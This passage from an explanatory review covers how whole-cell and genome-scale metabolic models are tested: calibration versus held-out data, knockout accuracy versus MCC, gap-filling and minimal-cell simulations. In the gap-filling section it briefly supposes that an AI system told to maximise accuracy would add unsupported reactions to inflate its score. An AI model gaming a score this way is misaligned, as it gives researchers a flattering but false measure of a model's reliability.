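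On the left, m is the number of RNA copies and k is the number of proteins made per copy per minute. On the right, P is the number of proteins, T is the doubling time and h is the protein's half-life. The T term accounts for dilution as the cell grows and divides, and the h term for breakdown. When Macklin and colleagues put in the data, the two sides agreed to within a factor of ten for 85% of proteins.

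For the other 15%, the team suspected that the half-lives were wrong. The model had been using the N-end rule, which estimates a protein's half-life from the amino acid at one end. For the proteins they later tested, the rule gave either 2 minutes or 10 hours. If T is 44 minutes, changing h from 2 minutes to 10 hours raises P about 21-fold, so one wrong half-life alone can cause a large mismatch.

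The team chose six proteins and predicted that three would have longer half-lives than the rule implied and three would have shorter ones. Laboratory measurements confirmed all six predictions. The team also tested CdsA, the enzyme from the sensitivity analysis. The rule gave it a short half-life, which left many simulated cells with too little CdsA to make enough membrane. The experiment indicated a half-life of around 10 hours, and with that value the simulated cells grew normally. The evidence for CdsA is weaker than for the six proteins because the team could only estimate its half-life roughly, and did so in cells that made unusually large amounts of it.

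The seven correct predictions show that combining the data could identify specific errors that nobody had found by checking the half-lives alone. They don't measure the whole model's success rate, because the team picked proteins with large mismatches.

### Is this just calibration?

The team calibrated the model to grow at the right speed, so an obvious objection is that the match to 44 minutes doesn't count in its favour. Macklin and colleagues answered by comparing the model with data they had withheld when building it. This is a good answer for only some of the comparisons, because they used several of the datasets during development.

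| What the model matched | How the team had already used it |
|---|---|
| Doubling time | To calculate the new RNA production values |
| Numbers of ribosomes and RNA polymerases | To help choose which parameters to change |
| Metabolic reaction rates | To help choose which enzyme limits to remove |
| Numbers of over 2,000 proteins | Not used to set parameters, but used to find suspect half-lives |
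| Seven protein half-lives | Not used: the measurements came after the predictions |

The protein counts are a fairly strong test. They correlated well with the simulation for proteins with at least 30 copies per cell, but there was no correlation for rarer proteins, which may be because instruments have trouble detecting them. The team corrected half-lives with newly measured values instead of fitting the half-lives to the protein counts, so the counts remained useful as a test.

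The simulations also reproduced the tendency of faster-growing bacteria to contain more RNA relative to protein, but this apparent success was close to guaranteed. *An expanded whole-cell model of E. coli links cellular physiology with mechanisms* (Ahn-Horst, Mille and colleagues, 2022) explains that the earlier model had fixed the amounts of RNA and protein in advance, which enforced the trend.

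Their expanded version computed growth from the state of the cell instead of using fixed rates for each type of food. The variation between cells became more realistic, but the average doubling time on glucose alone became less accurate, at 52.4 minutes compared with 47.7 in the earlier model and a published value of 37.7. On two foods the team had not used to set parameters, the model gave 31.3 and 40.9 minutes, compared with measured values of 26.6 and 30.1. The 36% error on the second food is disappointing, but it is more informative than a close match on a food used for tuning.

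### Swapping a part

The *E. coli* model now also exists in a modular form called vEcoli, built with the software framework Vivarium. In Vivarium, each part is a "process" that reads numbers, such as the number of ATP molecules, from shared "stores" and returns changes to them. The process's "ports" specify which stores it uses. Processes interact only through stores, so a modeller can replace one process without rewriting the others.

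*Process bigraphs and the architecture of compositional systems biology* (Agmon and Spangler, 2025) describes a newer version in which every port has a type that specifies what data it accepts, including units. One process can replace another only if the types are compatible. For example, the software can detect when someone connects a concentration to a port meant for a reaction rate.

To demonstrate a swap, they simulated microbes with a simple formula that computes growth from food concentration, then replaced the formula with flux balance analysis. Both versions read the same food concentrations and returned changes in food and biomass, so the rest of the simulation did not change. They also recreated a simulation from COMETS, an established program for microbes growing across a surface, and the total biomass agreed to within 0.1%.

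This is evidence that the software solves the equations correctly. It is only weak evidence about real microbes, because Agmon and Spangler chose most parameters to produce interesting behaviour and did not try to match any particular organism. A process with the right ports would fit into the model equally well even if its biology were wrong.

After replacing or adding a part, modellers should repeat the tests of the whole model. Skalnik, Cheah and colleagues (2023) did this in *Whole-cell modeling of E. coli colonies enables quantification of single-cell heterogeneity*, after rebuilding the *E. coli* model in Vivarium and adding 13 equations and 63 parameters for responses to antibiotics. They compared the new model with the protein and reaction-rate data used to test the original, and it agreed about as well or better. The average doubling time was 50.9 minutes, with a standard deviation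 of 4.6.

This procedure would suit parts written by AI. If an AI agent writes a new metabolism process, researchers can run the old and new processes inside the same cell model and compare the results. Agmon and Spangler already provide instructions that help agents write the code connecting existing simulators to the framework, and they report connecting more than a dozen simulators this way.

Even a faithful rebuild can change a model's results. Covert Lab's *Model Differences From wcEcoli* (2025) lists every known reason why vEcoli, the rebuild, differs from the original. One is that the developers converted the length of RNA a ribosome covers from nucleotides to amino acids. Three nucleotides code for one amino acid, so confusing the two would make the length wrong by a factor of three. Without such a list, it would be hard to tell whether a difference is a deliberate correction or a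 new mistake.

### Comparing a rewritten program step by step

According to Covert Lab's *Processes*, nearly all the processes in vEcoli take parameters from a single program, the parameter calculator. An error in it can affect most of the modeled cell. The Vivarium Collective, which develops the framework, rewrote the calculator as nine steps and compared the results with the old program's after each step.

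Vivarium Collective's *v2parca vs vEcoli ParCa* (2026) reports results for eight groups of parameters, all of which were identical in the two programs after step 1. Step 2 applies hand-made corrections to the measurements. After it, some RNA breakdown rates differed by up to 33%, and some translation efficiencies, which determine how much protein the cell makes from each RNA, differed by up to 19%. After step 3, the expression of at least one gene differed by 100%. Yet the average cell mass and the doubling time still matched exactly. Someone who compared only those two numbers would have thought the programs were equivalent, but comparing the parameters after each step showed that the differences began in step 2.

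The comparison left out step 9, and the two programs had processed partly different sets of growth conditions, which may explain some of the differences. Two days later, Vivarium Collective's *v2ecoli ParCa Workflow Report* (2026) compared only four steps and found differences after step 1 as well. One possible cause is that the team had downloaded new copies of ten input files the night before. Both comparisons come from software still under development, so they are more useful as examples of the method than as evidence of whether the rewrite is correct.

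### When testing the parts is not enough

Parts of a model sometimes depend on each other in ways that their individual tests don't cover. In a cell model, many processes need the same molecules at the same time. vEcoli handles this by having each process request what it needs and dividing the supply in proportion to the requests. In an example from the Covert Lab, process A requests 100 molecules and process B requests 400, but only 400 exist, so A gets 80 and B gets 320. If the processes took turns instead, A would get 100 and B 300, or B would get 400 and A nothing, depending on which went first.

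Vivarium Collective's *v2ecoli Architecture Comparison* (2026) shows how much the rule for sharing molecules can matter. The developers kept the same biological processes but let them take molecules in turn instead of sharing them proportionally. Over 42 simulated minutes, the cell's RNA mass differed from the original version's by up to 28% and its total mass by up to 6%. These figures are rough because the developers ran each version with only one random seed. Another version, which combined processes into fewer steps but kept proportional sharing, matched the original exactly. Tests of the individual processes could not have caught this problem, because the sharing rule was not part of any of them.

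Errors can also cancel. In the ribosome example, a model with 7,500 ribosomes that each add 40 amino acids per second has half the correct number of ribosomes working at twice the correct speed, so it still gives a doubling time of 50 minutes. If someone then corrects the speed to 20, the doubling time becomes 100 minutes, and the correction looks like a mistake. To catch this, modellers have to check quantities inside the cell as well as its overall growth, as Macklin and colleagues did when they looked at the numbers of ribosomes.

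Finally, some parts of a model have no data of their own. Even in *E. coli*, one of the best-studied organisms, Macklin and colleagues removed the limits on two linked enzymes because nobody had fully worked out how the cell controls them. The company with the obscure yeast might know the yeast's genome and growth rate but have no measurements of its enzymes, so most parts of the model would rely on data from better-known species. Testing those parts against data from baker's yeast would show only whether they describe baker's yeast, so the company would need to test the model against something it can measure in its own organism, such as whether the yeast still grows after losing a gene.

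## Gene-knockout and growth tests, from well-studied to little-studied organisms

In a knockout test, a modeller deletes a gene from the model and computes growth, while a laboratory deletes the same gene from a living cell and tries to grow it. The model fails the test if the real mutant dies when the model predicts growth, or grows when the model predicts none. The comparison doesn't require understanding how the model works, so it suits models that nobody has read.

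### Deleting genes and changing the food

In a genome-scale model, each reaction has a rule that states which genes it needs. If the reaction's enzyme consists of two proteins, from genes A and B, the rule is "A and B", and deleting either gene stops the reaction. If A and B instead make separate enzymes that can each catalyze the reaction (isoenzymes), the rule is "A or B", and the reaction stops only when both genes are deleted. To simulate a knockout, a program applies these rules, sets the rate of every stopped reaction to zero, and runs flux balance analysis again.

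In the toy cell, the gene for sugar uptake is clearly essential, but losing the gene for respiration only halves growth, so its classification is less clear. Bernstein, Akkas and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating E. coli genome‐scale metabolic model accuracy with high‐throughput mutant fitness data*, counted only computed rates below 0.001 per hour as no growth, so by their rule the respiration gene is not essential. *Comparative analysis of gene importance in Escherichia coli across growth conditions* counts a gene as important if losing it cuts computed growth by more than 50%, so the respiration gene is exactly at the cutoff.

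For *E. coli*, laboratories already have the Keio collection of 4,288 mutant strains, each missing one gene. Researchers can also mix thousands of mutants in one flask, each with its own DNA barcode, and use sequencing to find which become rarer as the culture grows. Or they can vary the nutrients instead of the genes, often on plastic plates with 96 small wells that each contain a different nutrient and a dye that changes colour when cells respire. They can test whole-cell models in similar ways, such as by comparing predictions with the growth rates of *Mycoplasma* mutants.

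### Why 90% accuracy can mean very little

Each comparison has one of four outcomes, which modellers put in a table called a confusion matrix:

| | Mutant grew | Mutant did not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted growth | a (true positive) | b (false positive) |
| Model predicted no growth | c (false negative) | d (true negative) |

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, (a + d)/(a + b + c + d). The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses the same four numbers differently:

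$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(b+d)(c+d)}}$$

The MCC is 1 if every prediction is right, around 0 if the predictions are no better than chance, and −1 if every prediction is wrong. Some researchers use "positive" to mean that a gene is essential, which swaps the labels in the table but doesn't change the MCC.

To see why the difference matters, suppose the company's yeast has 1,000 genes in its model and 100 of them are essential. Here are three invented models:

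| Model | Essential genes correctly identified | Dispensable genes wrongly called essential | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 90% | 0.34 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 90% | 0.58 |

Model A is the baseline that predicts growth every time. Its MCC formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. For model B, a = 870, b = 70, c = 30 and d = 30, so the numerator is 870 × 30 − 70 × 30 = 24,000, the denominator is about 71,200, and the MCC is 0.34. Model C finds essential genes much better, but its false alarms bring its accuracy down to the same 90%.

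The MCC weights both kinds of error equally, but one might matter more to the company than the other. If the model wrongly predicts that a mutant will grow, the company could spend months building a strain that dies. If it wrongly predicts death, the company misses an opportunity and probably never finds out.

### Results for *E. coli*

Weaver, Keseler and colleagues (2014), in *A genome-scale metabolic flux model of Escherichia coli K–12*, describe a model that software generates from EcoCyc, a database of published knowledge about this bacterium. They simulated the loss of each of the model's 1,445 genes with glucose as the food and compared the results mainly with the Keio collection:

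| | Mutant grew | Mutant did not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted growth | 1,175 | 58 |
| Model predicted no growth | 12 | 200 |

The accuracy is 95.2%, compared with 82.1% for always predicting growth. The MCC is 0.83, and the model identified 200 of the 258 genes that counted as essential. This is a strong result for a method that does not model how cells regulate their genes.

However, the score depends on what counts as growth. In the figures above, very slow growers count as dead, with a cut-off originally set at the slowest ninth of the Keio mutants. If only mutants with no perceptible growth after 48 hours count as dead, 95 mutants move from the right column to the left. For the same predictions, accuracy then falls to 92.6% and the MCC to 0.68.

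The team also measured the 95.2% accuracy on data they had already used. They investigated the wrong predictions, corrected the database where the literature supported a change, and reported accuracy after the corrections. They also used a shortened "core" list of the materials a cell must make to grow, which earlier modellers had designed partly to match the known essential genes. With a longer list based on the composition of healthy cells, accuracy was 92.0%. The test was therefore partly calibration, but comparing the model with experiments and the literature also led to more than 80 updates to EcoCyc.

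Weaver and colleagues' model correctly predicted whether cells would grow on 348 of 431 media (80.7%). It was right for all 22 standard laboratory media, 80.5% of 313 nutrient tests with oxygen and 77.1% of 96 without. Always predicting growth would have been right for about 56% of the media. The model clearly beat that baseline, but its MCC was only about 0.62. Here too, the team had made corrections first.

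Many of the errors came from gaps in what biologists know, such as how the cell takes up an unusual sugar. Others came from regulation that the model leaves out. For instance, *E. coli* has a transporter that can bring in citrate, but most strains don't make it when oxygen is present. The model includes the transporter but not its regulation, so it wrongly predicts growth on citrate.

Monk and colleagues published a newer *E. coli* model, iML1515, in 2017. It covers 1,515 genes, about twice as many as the first such model, from 2000. *Current status and applications of genome-scale metabolic models* reports that it predicted essential genes with 93.4% accuracy across 16 foods, compared with 89.9% for the previous version on the same data.

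### When the experiment is wrong

When a model and a laboratory result disagree, the laboratory result may be wrong. Weaver and colleagues used four sets of measurements for nutrients with oxygen, and left out 70 of the 383 nutrients because the measurements conflicted. They also listed 14 genes for which the large knockout screen was probably wrong and the model right. In one case, the screen recorded a mutant growing on glucose, but older, more careful experiments had shown that such mutants need several amino acids in their food.

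Other disagreements came from the medium. Some mutants that cannot use sulfate, the intended sulfur source, grew in one screen but not in another. The first screen used a buffer called MOPS, which contains sulfur that *E. coli* can extract. If a modeller listed only the intended nutrients, even a correct model would wrongly predict that these mutants could not grow in that screen.

Bernstein and colleagues found a much more misleading case when they tested four *E. coli* models, published between 2003 and 2017, against barcode data on thousands of mutants grown on 25 foods. They had dropped two other foods, sucrose and mannitol, because of known mistakes in preparing the media. iML1515 had an overall accuracy of 93.8%, one percentage point higher than its predecessor. But a modeller could raise this number by adding genes that do nothing in either the model or the cell, since each would add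 25 correct predictions of growth.

The team therefore preferred a measure that focuses on essential genes. To calculate it, one lists the mutants from sickest to healthiest and moves a cut-off down the list. At each position, precision is the share of mutants above the cut-off for which the model predicted no growth, and recall is the share of all the model's no-growth predictions that are above the cut-off. Plotting precision against recall gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 if the model's no-growth predictions are exactly the sickest mutants. By this measure, the models had been getting steadily worse since 2003.

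Much of the problem was 21 genes for making vitamins and related compounds. The medium contained none of these compounds, so the models predicted that the mutants would die, but the mutants grew well. There were two likely explanations:

- **Carry-over.** Cells can bring a supply from the richer medium they grew in before. Mutants that could not make thiamin, for example, did fairly well for 5 generations but badly by 12.
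- **Cross-feeding.** Mutants can live on what their neighbours release. Those unable to make biotin still did fairly well after 12 generations, by which time any original supply would have been diluted about 4,000-fold. In another study, such mutants grew on plates with other colonies nearby but not alone in liquid.

When the team added the vitamins to the simulated medium, the trend reversed and the newer models performed better than the older ones. This is partly because the newer models include more of these vitamins among the things a cell needs, so they correctly require the genes for making them. A wrong assumption about the medium had made this improvement look like a defect. An AI system that revises a model whenever it disagrees with data could easily undo such an improvement.

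Other errors came from the model itself, particularly in its treatment of isoenzymes, which are different enzymes that catalyse the same reaction. In iML1515, the enzyme from the gene *dmlA* can replace the one from *leuB*, so the model predicts that deleting *leuB* has no effect. Real cells make much of the *dmlA* enzyme only when D-malate is present, so the mutant grows poorly on most foods. Corrao, He and colleagues (2024), in *A compact model of Escherichia coli core and biosynthetic metabolism*, describe a similar problem with two enzymes that catalyse the same step in sugar breakdown, one of which normally contributes very little. They built a smaller model of 360 genes and labelled each enzyme as primary or secondary for its reaction.

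Correcting a single gene usually changed the result on all 25 foods, so Bernstein and colleagues could improve the score considerably with a few changes. For the same reason, the thousands of gene–food pairs amount to far fewer independent tests.

### From one strain to many

The easiest step away from the standard laboratory strain is to other strains of the same species. *Rare metabolic gene essentiality is a determinant of microniche adaptation* (Ardalani, Phaneuf and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 67 *E. coli* strains with growth tests on 96 foods. The models were right 99% of the time, while predicting "no growth" every time would have scored 63%. The team excluded results where repeat experiments disagreed, which is reasonable but makes the test easier. They had checked 59 of the 67 models in earlier work, though the 8 new ones did about as well.

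This is impressive, but the strains have a lot in common. Of the 2,753 reactions in the team's catalogue for the species, 2,684 occur in nearly all strains. Copying the results from a familiar strain would therefore be a good baseline for a new one.

That baseline can be hard to beat. *Pan-genome-scale metabolic modeling of Bacillus subtilis reveals functionally distinct groups* reports 92% accuracy for eight strains of another well-studied bacterium on 80 foods, but the model had already been corrected with the same data. Only eight of the foods gave different results in different strains, so measuring one strain and copying its results to the other seven would have given the right answer at least 90% of the time. In *pAo*, a study of the mould *Aspergillus oryzae*, models of eight strains predicted identical growth yields, although the real strains grew quite differently.

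Ardalani and colleagues also compared knockout predictions for 850 genes in 12 strains with published experiments, and found an accuracy of 93% and an MCC of 0.78. For rare genes, which occur in fewer than about 7% of strains, accuracy was slightly higher at 95%, but predicting that every rare gene was dispensable would have given 93%. The models identified only 6 of the 21 cases in which a rare gene was essential, and the MCC for rare genes was 0.51.

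All six positive predictions were correct, which gives some reason to trust the models when they mark a rare gene as essential. They are much less reliable when they mark one as dispensable. Even within *E. coli*, the predictions were weakest for the genes that make a strain unusual.

### From one species to another

*Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that causes serious infections, is less familiar than *E. coli* but still well known. In *An updated genome-scale metabolic network reconstruction of Pseudomonas aeruginosa PA14*, Payne, Renz and colleagues (2021) improved an existing model by hand without using the knockout data, which they held out for testing. Accuracy was 91%, which the team described as near the 93% for iML1515. But the MCC was only 0.50, much lower than the 0.78 in the multi-strain *E. coli* test, a gap that accuracy alone would not have shown. The experiments used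 different media and methods, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the difference between species.

Few organisms get this much attention. For most, a modeller starts with a program that builds a model automatically from a genome. People had already used such programs to model hundreds of microorganisms, but nobody had evaluated them systematically before Mendoza, Olivier and colleagues compared them in *A systematic assessment of current genome-scale metabolic reconstruction tools* (2019).

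Gralka (2026) tested four tools on 186 marine bacteria in *The Promise and Limitations of Metabolic Trait Prediction Across Diverse Bacteria*. CarveMe, KBase and gapseq (introduced by Zimmermann, Kaleta and Waschina, 2021) build full models, while GapMind only checks whether a genome appears to contain all the genes of a pathway. Each tool covered between 50 and 57 simple foods.

| Tool | Correct predictions |
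|---|---|
| KBase | 70% |
| GapMind | 69% |
| gapseq | 61% |
| CarveMe | 59% |
| Shuffled baseline | 44–54% |

For the baseline, Gralka kept the number of foods each strain could grow on but shuffled which foods they were. All four tools beat this baseline on average, so the genomes contain useful information. But every major group of bacteria included strains for which the predictions were no better than chance. Only one of 186 strains grew on the amino acid methionine, yet the tools predicted growth on it for a large fraction of them.

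For three of the four tools, most errors were predictions of growth that did not happen. A strain may have all the enzymes for a food but be unable to bring it into the cell, or it may not switch the genes on. A damaged gene may also be recognisable but no longer work. An automatic tool can also reproduce errors made by databases or AI systems in assigning functions to enzymes.

Predictions were better for polysaccharides, which are long chains of sugars. A bacterium often needs only one specialised enzyme to start breaking them down. The success rates for growth and no growth averaged 80% for these sugars. That figure may be somewhat too high, because Gralka used the same growth data to select the most predictive enzyme families. Still, it makes sense that a trait that depends on one distinctive enzyme is easier to predict than one that depends on a whole network.

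### Gap-filling

A draft model made from a genome usually can't grow, because the software has failed to recognise the gene for some necessary step. Gap-filling repairs this by adding reactions from a database until the model grows. One common version solves this problem:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i w_i y_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad Sv = 0, \quad v_{growth} \ge g, \quad 0 \le v_i \le U y_i$$

Here S includes both the candidate reactions and those already in the draft. The number $y_i$ is 1 if the program adds candidate i and 0 if it does not, and U is a large limit that lets a candidate reaction run only if the program has added it. The penalty $w_i$ can be higher for reactions with less genetic evidence, and g is the lowest acceptable growth rate. The program looks for the set of additions with the lowest total penalty that lets the model grow at a rate of at least g.

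Suppose a draft of the toy cell lacks sugar uptake. The database contains that reaction and another that takes in a different compound from the medium and turns it into sugar. Adding either one restores growth, so growth alone can't show which is right. Now suppose the draft has sugar uptake but lacks respiration. The model still grows, at a rate of 2 instead of 4, so if g is 1, the program adds nothing and respiration is still missing.

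After gap-filling, growth on the chosen medium is no longer evidence for the model, because the program adds reactions until the model grows on that medium. Growth on other foods is still a fair test. Knockout tests are still useful, but gap-filling can distort them. An added reaction often has no gene attached, so no simulated deletion can remove it. If that reaction bypasses a missing enzyme, the simulated mutant will survive whether or not the real one does.

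The growth medium can also be a guess. *pan-Draft*, which used gapseq to build models from many genomes, reports that gapseq can predict a medium from the draft model and then fill gaps so that the model grows on it. Growth on a predicted medium doesn't even show that the model agrees with an observation.

*Selecting methods for draft GEM generation in multicellular eukaryotes* reports an extreme example, in which the tool PlantSEED produced the same network of 1,121 reactions from the genomes of a mosquito, a hamster and a brown alga. The tool's name indicates that it was made for plants, so this was a harsh test, but someone who saw only one of the models might have found it reasonable.

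The kefir bacterium *Lentilactobacillus kefiri* is a more typical little-studied organism. In *Evaluation of Genome-Scale Model Reconstruction Strategies for Lentilactobacillus kefiri DH5*, researchers built models of it with several tools. Two did not grow on the laboratory medium even after gap-filling. The researchers rejected the CarveMe model, although it had the highest MEMOTE score, because it contained 532 gap-filled reactions with no gene and 343 with unbalanced charges.

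Hand-built models need gap-filling too. *Genome-scale flux balance analysis reveals redox trade-offs in the metabolism* describes a model of *Methylacidiphilum fumariolicum*, a microbe that lives in hot, acidic places. The model's builders removed more than 400 reactions they could find no gene for, then added 101 by hand so that the modeled cell could make everything it needs.

Machine learning can now choose which reactions to add to a draft model. *Metabolic modeling unveils potential probiotic roles of Flavonifractor plautii* used a program called CHESHIRE, which learns patterns in how reactions connect and ranks candidates by how well they fit. The researchers added the top 25, 50, 100 or 200 candidates to each of two drafts of one gut bacterium, which gave them ten models including the original drafts. A high rank is some evidence that an organism has a reaction, but a common reaction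 could rank highly even if the organism lacks it.

The practical harm from gap-filling is less clear. When Gralka ran gapseq without gap-filling, 31% of predictions were false positives, compared with 35% with it. GapMind, which does no gap-filling, also produced many false positives. Most of the wrong predictions of growth in that study therefore probably had other causes. For some tools, many strains had no working model without gap-filling, so skipping it was often impossible.

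The temptation to add unsupported reactions is greatest when someone is trying to raise a score. The *P. aeruginosa* model was right on 81 of 91 foods, and five of its ten errors came from missing pathways. Payne and colleagues could have added reactions to fix all five and reported about 95% instead of 89%, but they left the errors in place because they had found too little evidence for the pathways. An AI system instructed to maximise accuracy would have no reason to do the same unless its score also penalised unsupported reactions.

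### The best tests are where models are least needed

Researchers can often look up whether an *E. coli* mutant grows on glucose. Several laboratories have probably grown the mutant already, and the result may have influenced how the model was built. For the company's yeast, there may be no collection of mutants and hardly any growth data. A model would therefore save the company far more work than it would save an *E. coli* laboratory, but the company has much less reason to trust it.

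Even within a single species, some strains are much better studied than others. *Multi-strain analysis of Pseudomonas putida reveals the metabolic and genetic diversity* reports that one strain of this soil bacterium has a large literature and a high-quality model, while 40 others had little experimental data and no available genome sequences. The researchers filled part of the gap by testing 24 strains, including the well-studied one, on 190 nutrients. They could test only strains that grew in a chemically defined medium.

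The company could run a similar test by growing the normal yeast on a plate of 96 foods, which requires no genetic engineering. The foods that nobody used for gap-filling would provide a held-out test. The model's accuracy should be compared with that of a simple baseline, such as assuming that the yeast grows on whatever baker's yeast grows on. The most informative foods are those where their predictions differ.

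Knockouts take more work, so it matters which ones the company chooses. If one gene in ten is essential, ten random deletions will include only about one essential gene, and a model that always predicts growth will be right about nine times. The company would learn more from deleting ten genes that the model predicts are essential but whose counterparts in baker's yeast are dispensable. If most of those turn out to be essential, the model has captured something about this yeast that could not have been copied from a better-known one.

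## Whole-cell simulations compared with living cells

A knockout test of a metabolic model usually checks only whether the mutant grows. A whole-cell model also computes how fast the mutant grows, how many copies of each protein it contains and when it starts copying its DNA, so many more results can be compared with a living cell. But its builders need far more data to set it up, which makes it harder to find measurements they haven't already used.

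### Fitted data and independent data

Karr and colleagues used most of the measurements they collected for *Mycoplasma genitalium* as published, but some conflicted. For example, the measured amount of DNA per cell was less than a third of the calculated mass of the chromosome, although a cell needs a complete chromosome to live. After resolving such conflicts, the team simulated 128 normal cells and compared them first with the data they had used to train the model, then with data they had not used.

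| Comparison | Used to build the model? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | Yes | 9.0 hours measured, 8.9 for the median simulated cell |
| Chemical composition | Yes | Consistent |
| Gene expression | Yes | R² = 0.68 |
| Flow through metabolic pathways | No | Over 100 times more through the main sugar pathway than through two others, as in earlier reports |
| Concentrations of compounds | No | Within tenfold of *E. coli* values for all compounds in one dataset and 70% in another |
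| Protein production | No | In bursts, as in studies of single cells |

The independent comparisons cover a lot of biology, but most accept fairly large errors. If the measured concentration of a compound is 1 millimolar, any prediction from 0.1 to 10 millimolar counts as a match. The measured concentrations also come from *E. coli*, a very different bacterium from the one simulated, so even a perfect match would not necessarily mean the simulation is accurate.

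Karr and colleagues acknowledged that much of their data came from other organisms. *M. genitalium* is hard to study because it resists most antibiotics, has no chemically defined growth medium and is so small that seeing inside it takes advanced microscopy. They wrote that full validation would require a model of a more convenient species such as *E. coli*, and some of them later helped to build an *E. coli* model. Some predictions could not be compared with any data. The model computes more than 30,000 collisions between proteins on the chromosome in each cell cycle, and no experiment at the time could count them.

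The team also compared the model's predictions of which genes are essential with an earlier knockout study. The model was right for 316 of 401 genes, or 79%. However, 341 of those genes were essential, as most are in an organism with so few genes, so calling every gene essential would have been right 85% of the time. The model's predictions still contain information that this guess lacks, since their Matthews correlation coefficient is about 0.44 and the guess's is 0. The model was right 95% of the time when it called a gene essential, but only 39% of the time when it called one dispensable.

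### Growth rates of 86 mutants

Sanghvi, Regot and colleagues (2013), in *Accelerated discovery via a whole-cell model*, tested the same model more stringently. They measured the growth rates of all 86 *M. genitalium* mutants that had lost one gene and still grew well enough to measure. They grew each mutant at least six times and simulated it at least five times. They counted a prediction as wrong if the simulated and measured growth rates differed by at least 20% and the difference was statistically significant.

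By this rule the model was right about 72 of the 86 mutants, or 84%. But most of these mutants grow about as fast as normal cells, so guessing that all of them grow at the normal rate would be right about 81, or 94%. The team reported this comparison themselves. Agreement is also fairly weak evidence here, because noisy measurements make a significant difference harder to find.

However, neither the baseline nor ordinary flux balance analysis can explain why a particular mutant grows slowly. For mutants missing metabolic genes, flux balance analysis predicted either zero growth or about the normal rate, while the whole-cell model's predictions ranged from zero to 115% of normal. Sanghvi and colleagues therefore decided that the most useful data were those the model predicted incorrectly.

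Four of the 14 mutants had lost genes whose function was largely or completely unknown. For each of the other ten, the team proposed an error or omission in the model. Three of these proposals, all involving metabolism, were testable with established laboratory methods.

### From slow growth to the speed of an enzyme

A cell that loses one enzyme can sometimes survive by relying on another. To find these backups, the team used reduced costs, which are numbers that flux balance analysis produces along with the growth rate. Here, a reaction's reduced cost measures how much growth would change if the limit on that reaction moved by one unit. In the toy cell from the first section, growth was

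$$v_4 = \frac{v_1 + 4v_3}{6}$$

Raising the limit on respiration ($v_3$) by 1 therefore adds 0.67 to growth, while raising the limit on sugar uptake ($v_1$) by 1 adds only 0.17, so respiration is the tightest bottleneck. Raising the limit on fermentation would add nothing, because fermentation was not at its limit.

When the team deleted the gene *thyA* from the model, two reactions that were not bottlenecks in the normal cell became bottlenecks. The enzyme Tdk catalyses both, and one of them makes a DNA building block that the lost enzyme normally makes. For the gene *deoD*, the calculation gave three candidates, but only the enzyme Pdp could make up for its loss.

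The method found no backup for the gene *MG_039*, probably because the reactions around it form interlocking cycles. The team instead limited other reactions in the simulation and looked for one that the mutant needed much more than the normal cell did. The clearest case was the reaction catalyzed by the enzyme GlpK.

The model already contained the backup enzyme in all three cases, so a missing reaction couldn't explain the errors. The team suspected that the enzymes' speeds, which they had taken from other species, were wrong. They reran the simulations with many values of each enzyme's $k_{cat}$, its top speed per molecule. They kept the values that brought each mutant's simulated growth rate to within 0.015 per hour (about 20% of the normal growth rate) of the measured rate without changing the normal cell much. Then they put the three *M. genitalium* genes into *E. coli*, purified the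 enzymes and measured how fast they worked.

| Lost gene | Backup enzyme | Predicted $k_{cat}$ (per second) | Measured $k_{cat}$ (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *thyA* | Tdk | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| *deoD* | Pdp | 0.5, with no upper limit | 78.1 |
| *MG_039* | GlpK | 0.46 | 0.80 |

For Tdk, both the prediction and the measurement were ranges. The table gives the single values that the team entered into the model, so the exact match is less remarkable than it looks.

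For Pdp, the measured rate is 156 times the predicted value but still agrees with the prediction, because the predicted range had no upper limit. Once a backup enzyme is fast enough, it no longer limits growth, so researchers can't use growth rates to work out how much faster it is. The prediction could have failed only if the enzyme had been too slow.

The results are still impressive because the team predicted the new values before measuring them, and the old values were wrong by a factor of at least 10 and in one case about 10,000. Surprisingly, the growth of a whole population of cells can reveal the speed of one kind of molecule.

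However, a simpler method might have come close for two of the enzymes, Tdk and Pdp. Karr and colleagues had already noticed in 2012 that the rates the model needed for them were consistent with published measurements from closer relatives of *M. genitalium* than the distant ones that supplied the original values. Taking each value from the nearest relative would therefore have been a good baseline.

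Using the measured rates improved the model's predictions for all three mutants without worsening its predictions for the others. For *MG_039*, though, the model did better with the predicted rate of 0.46 than with the measured rate of 0.80, which suggests another error in a related part of the model. The error may be that the model ignored how much glycerol, GlpK's raw material, the cell contains. By the enzyme equation in the first section, a glycerol concentration of about 1.35 times $K_M$ would reduce the effective rate from 0.80 to 0.46. This would explain the mismatch, but the team couldn't check it because they had no measurement of glycerol inside the cell.

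Sanghvi and colleagues cautioned that these were "only three instances of validation" and that more work was needed to establish that the model could predict molecular properties. They had chosen the three cases for being testable, so the success rate may not apply to the rest. Even if all three repaired mutants now match, the model gets 75 of 86 right, or 87%, still below the baseline's 94%.

### A cell with fewer than 500 genes

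Choosing a simpler cell also makes a whole-cell model easier to check. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made one, JCVI-syn3A, by synthesising the genome of a bacterium and leaving out genes it did not need in the laboratory. It has 493 genes, fewer than any known natural cell, and very few regulatory proteins.

That is only slightly fewer than the 525 genes of *M. genitalium*, but JCVI-syn3A has other advantages. It grows in a defined medium, so modellers know exactly what it can take in. Also, only about 20% of its protein-coding genes have an unclear function, compared with 38% of genes in *E. coli*, according to *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022).

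In that 2022 work, the team simulated only the first 20 minutes of the cell's life in three dimensions, because doing so required so much computation. For the full life cycle, they treated the cell as a well-stirred mixture. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues simulated the full cycle in three dimensions in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (2026). Their model includes metabolism, DNA replication, RNA and protein production, membrane growth and cell division, but it does not follow individual atoms.

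QCB (2026), the research centre at the University of Illinois where the team works, reports that 50 simulations took 15,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), or about 300 GPU hours per cell. Each simulated cell occupied two GPUs for four to six days. A test like the one on *M. genitalium* would take roughly 740,000 GPU hours, nearly 50 times as many, if it deleted each of the 493 genes in turn and simulated five cells per mutant.

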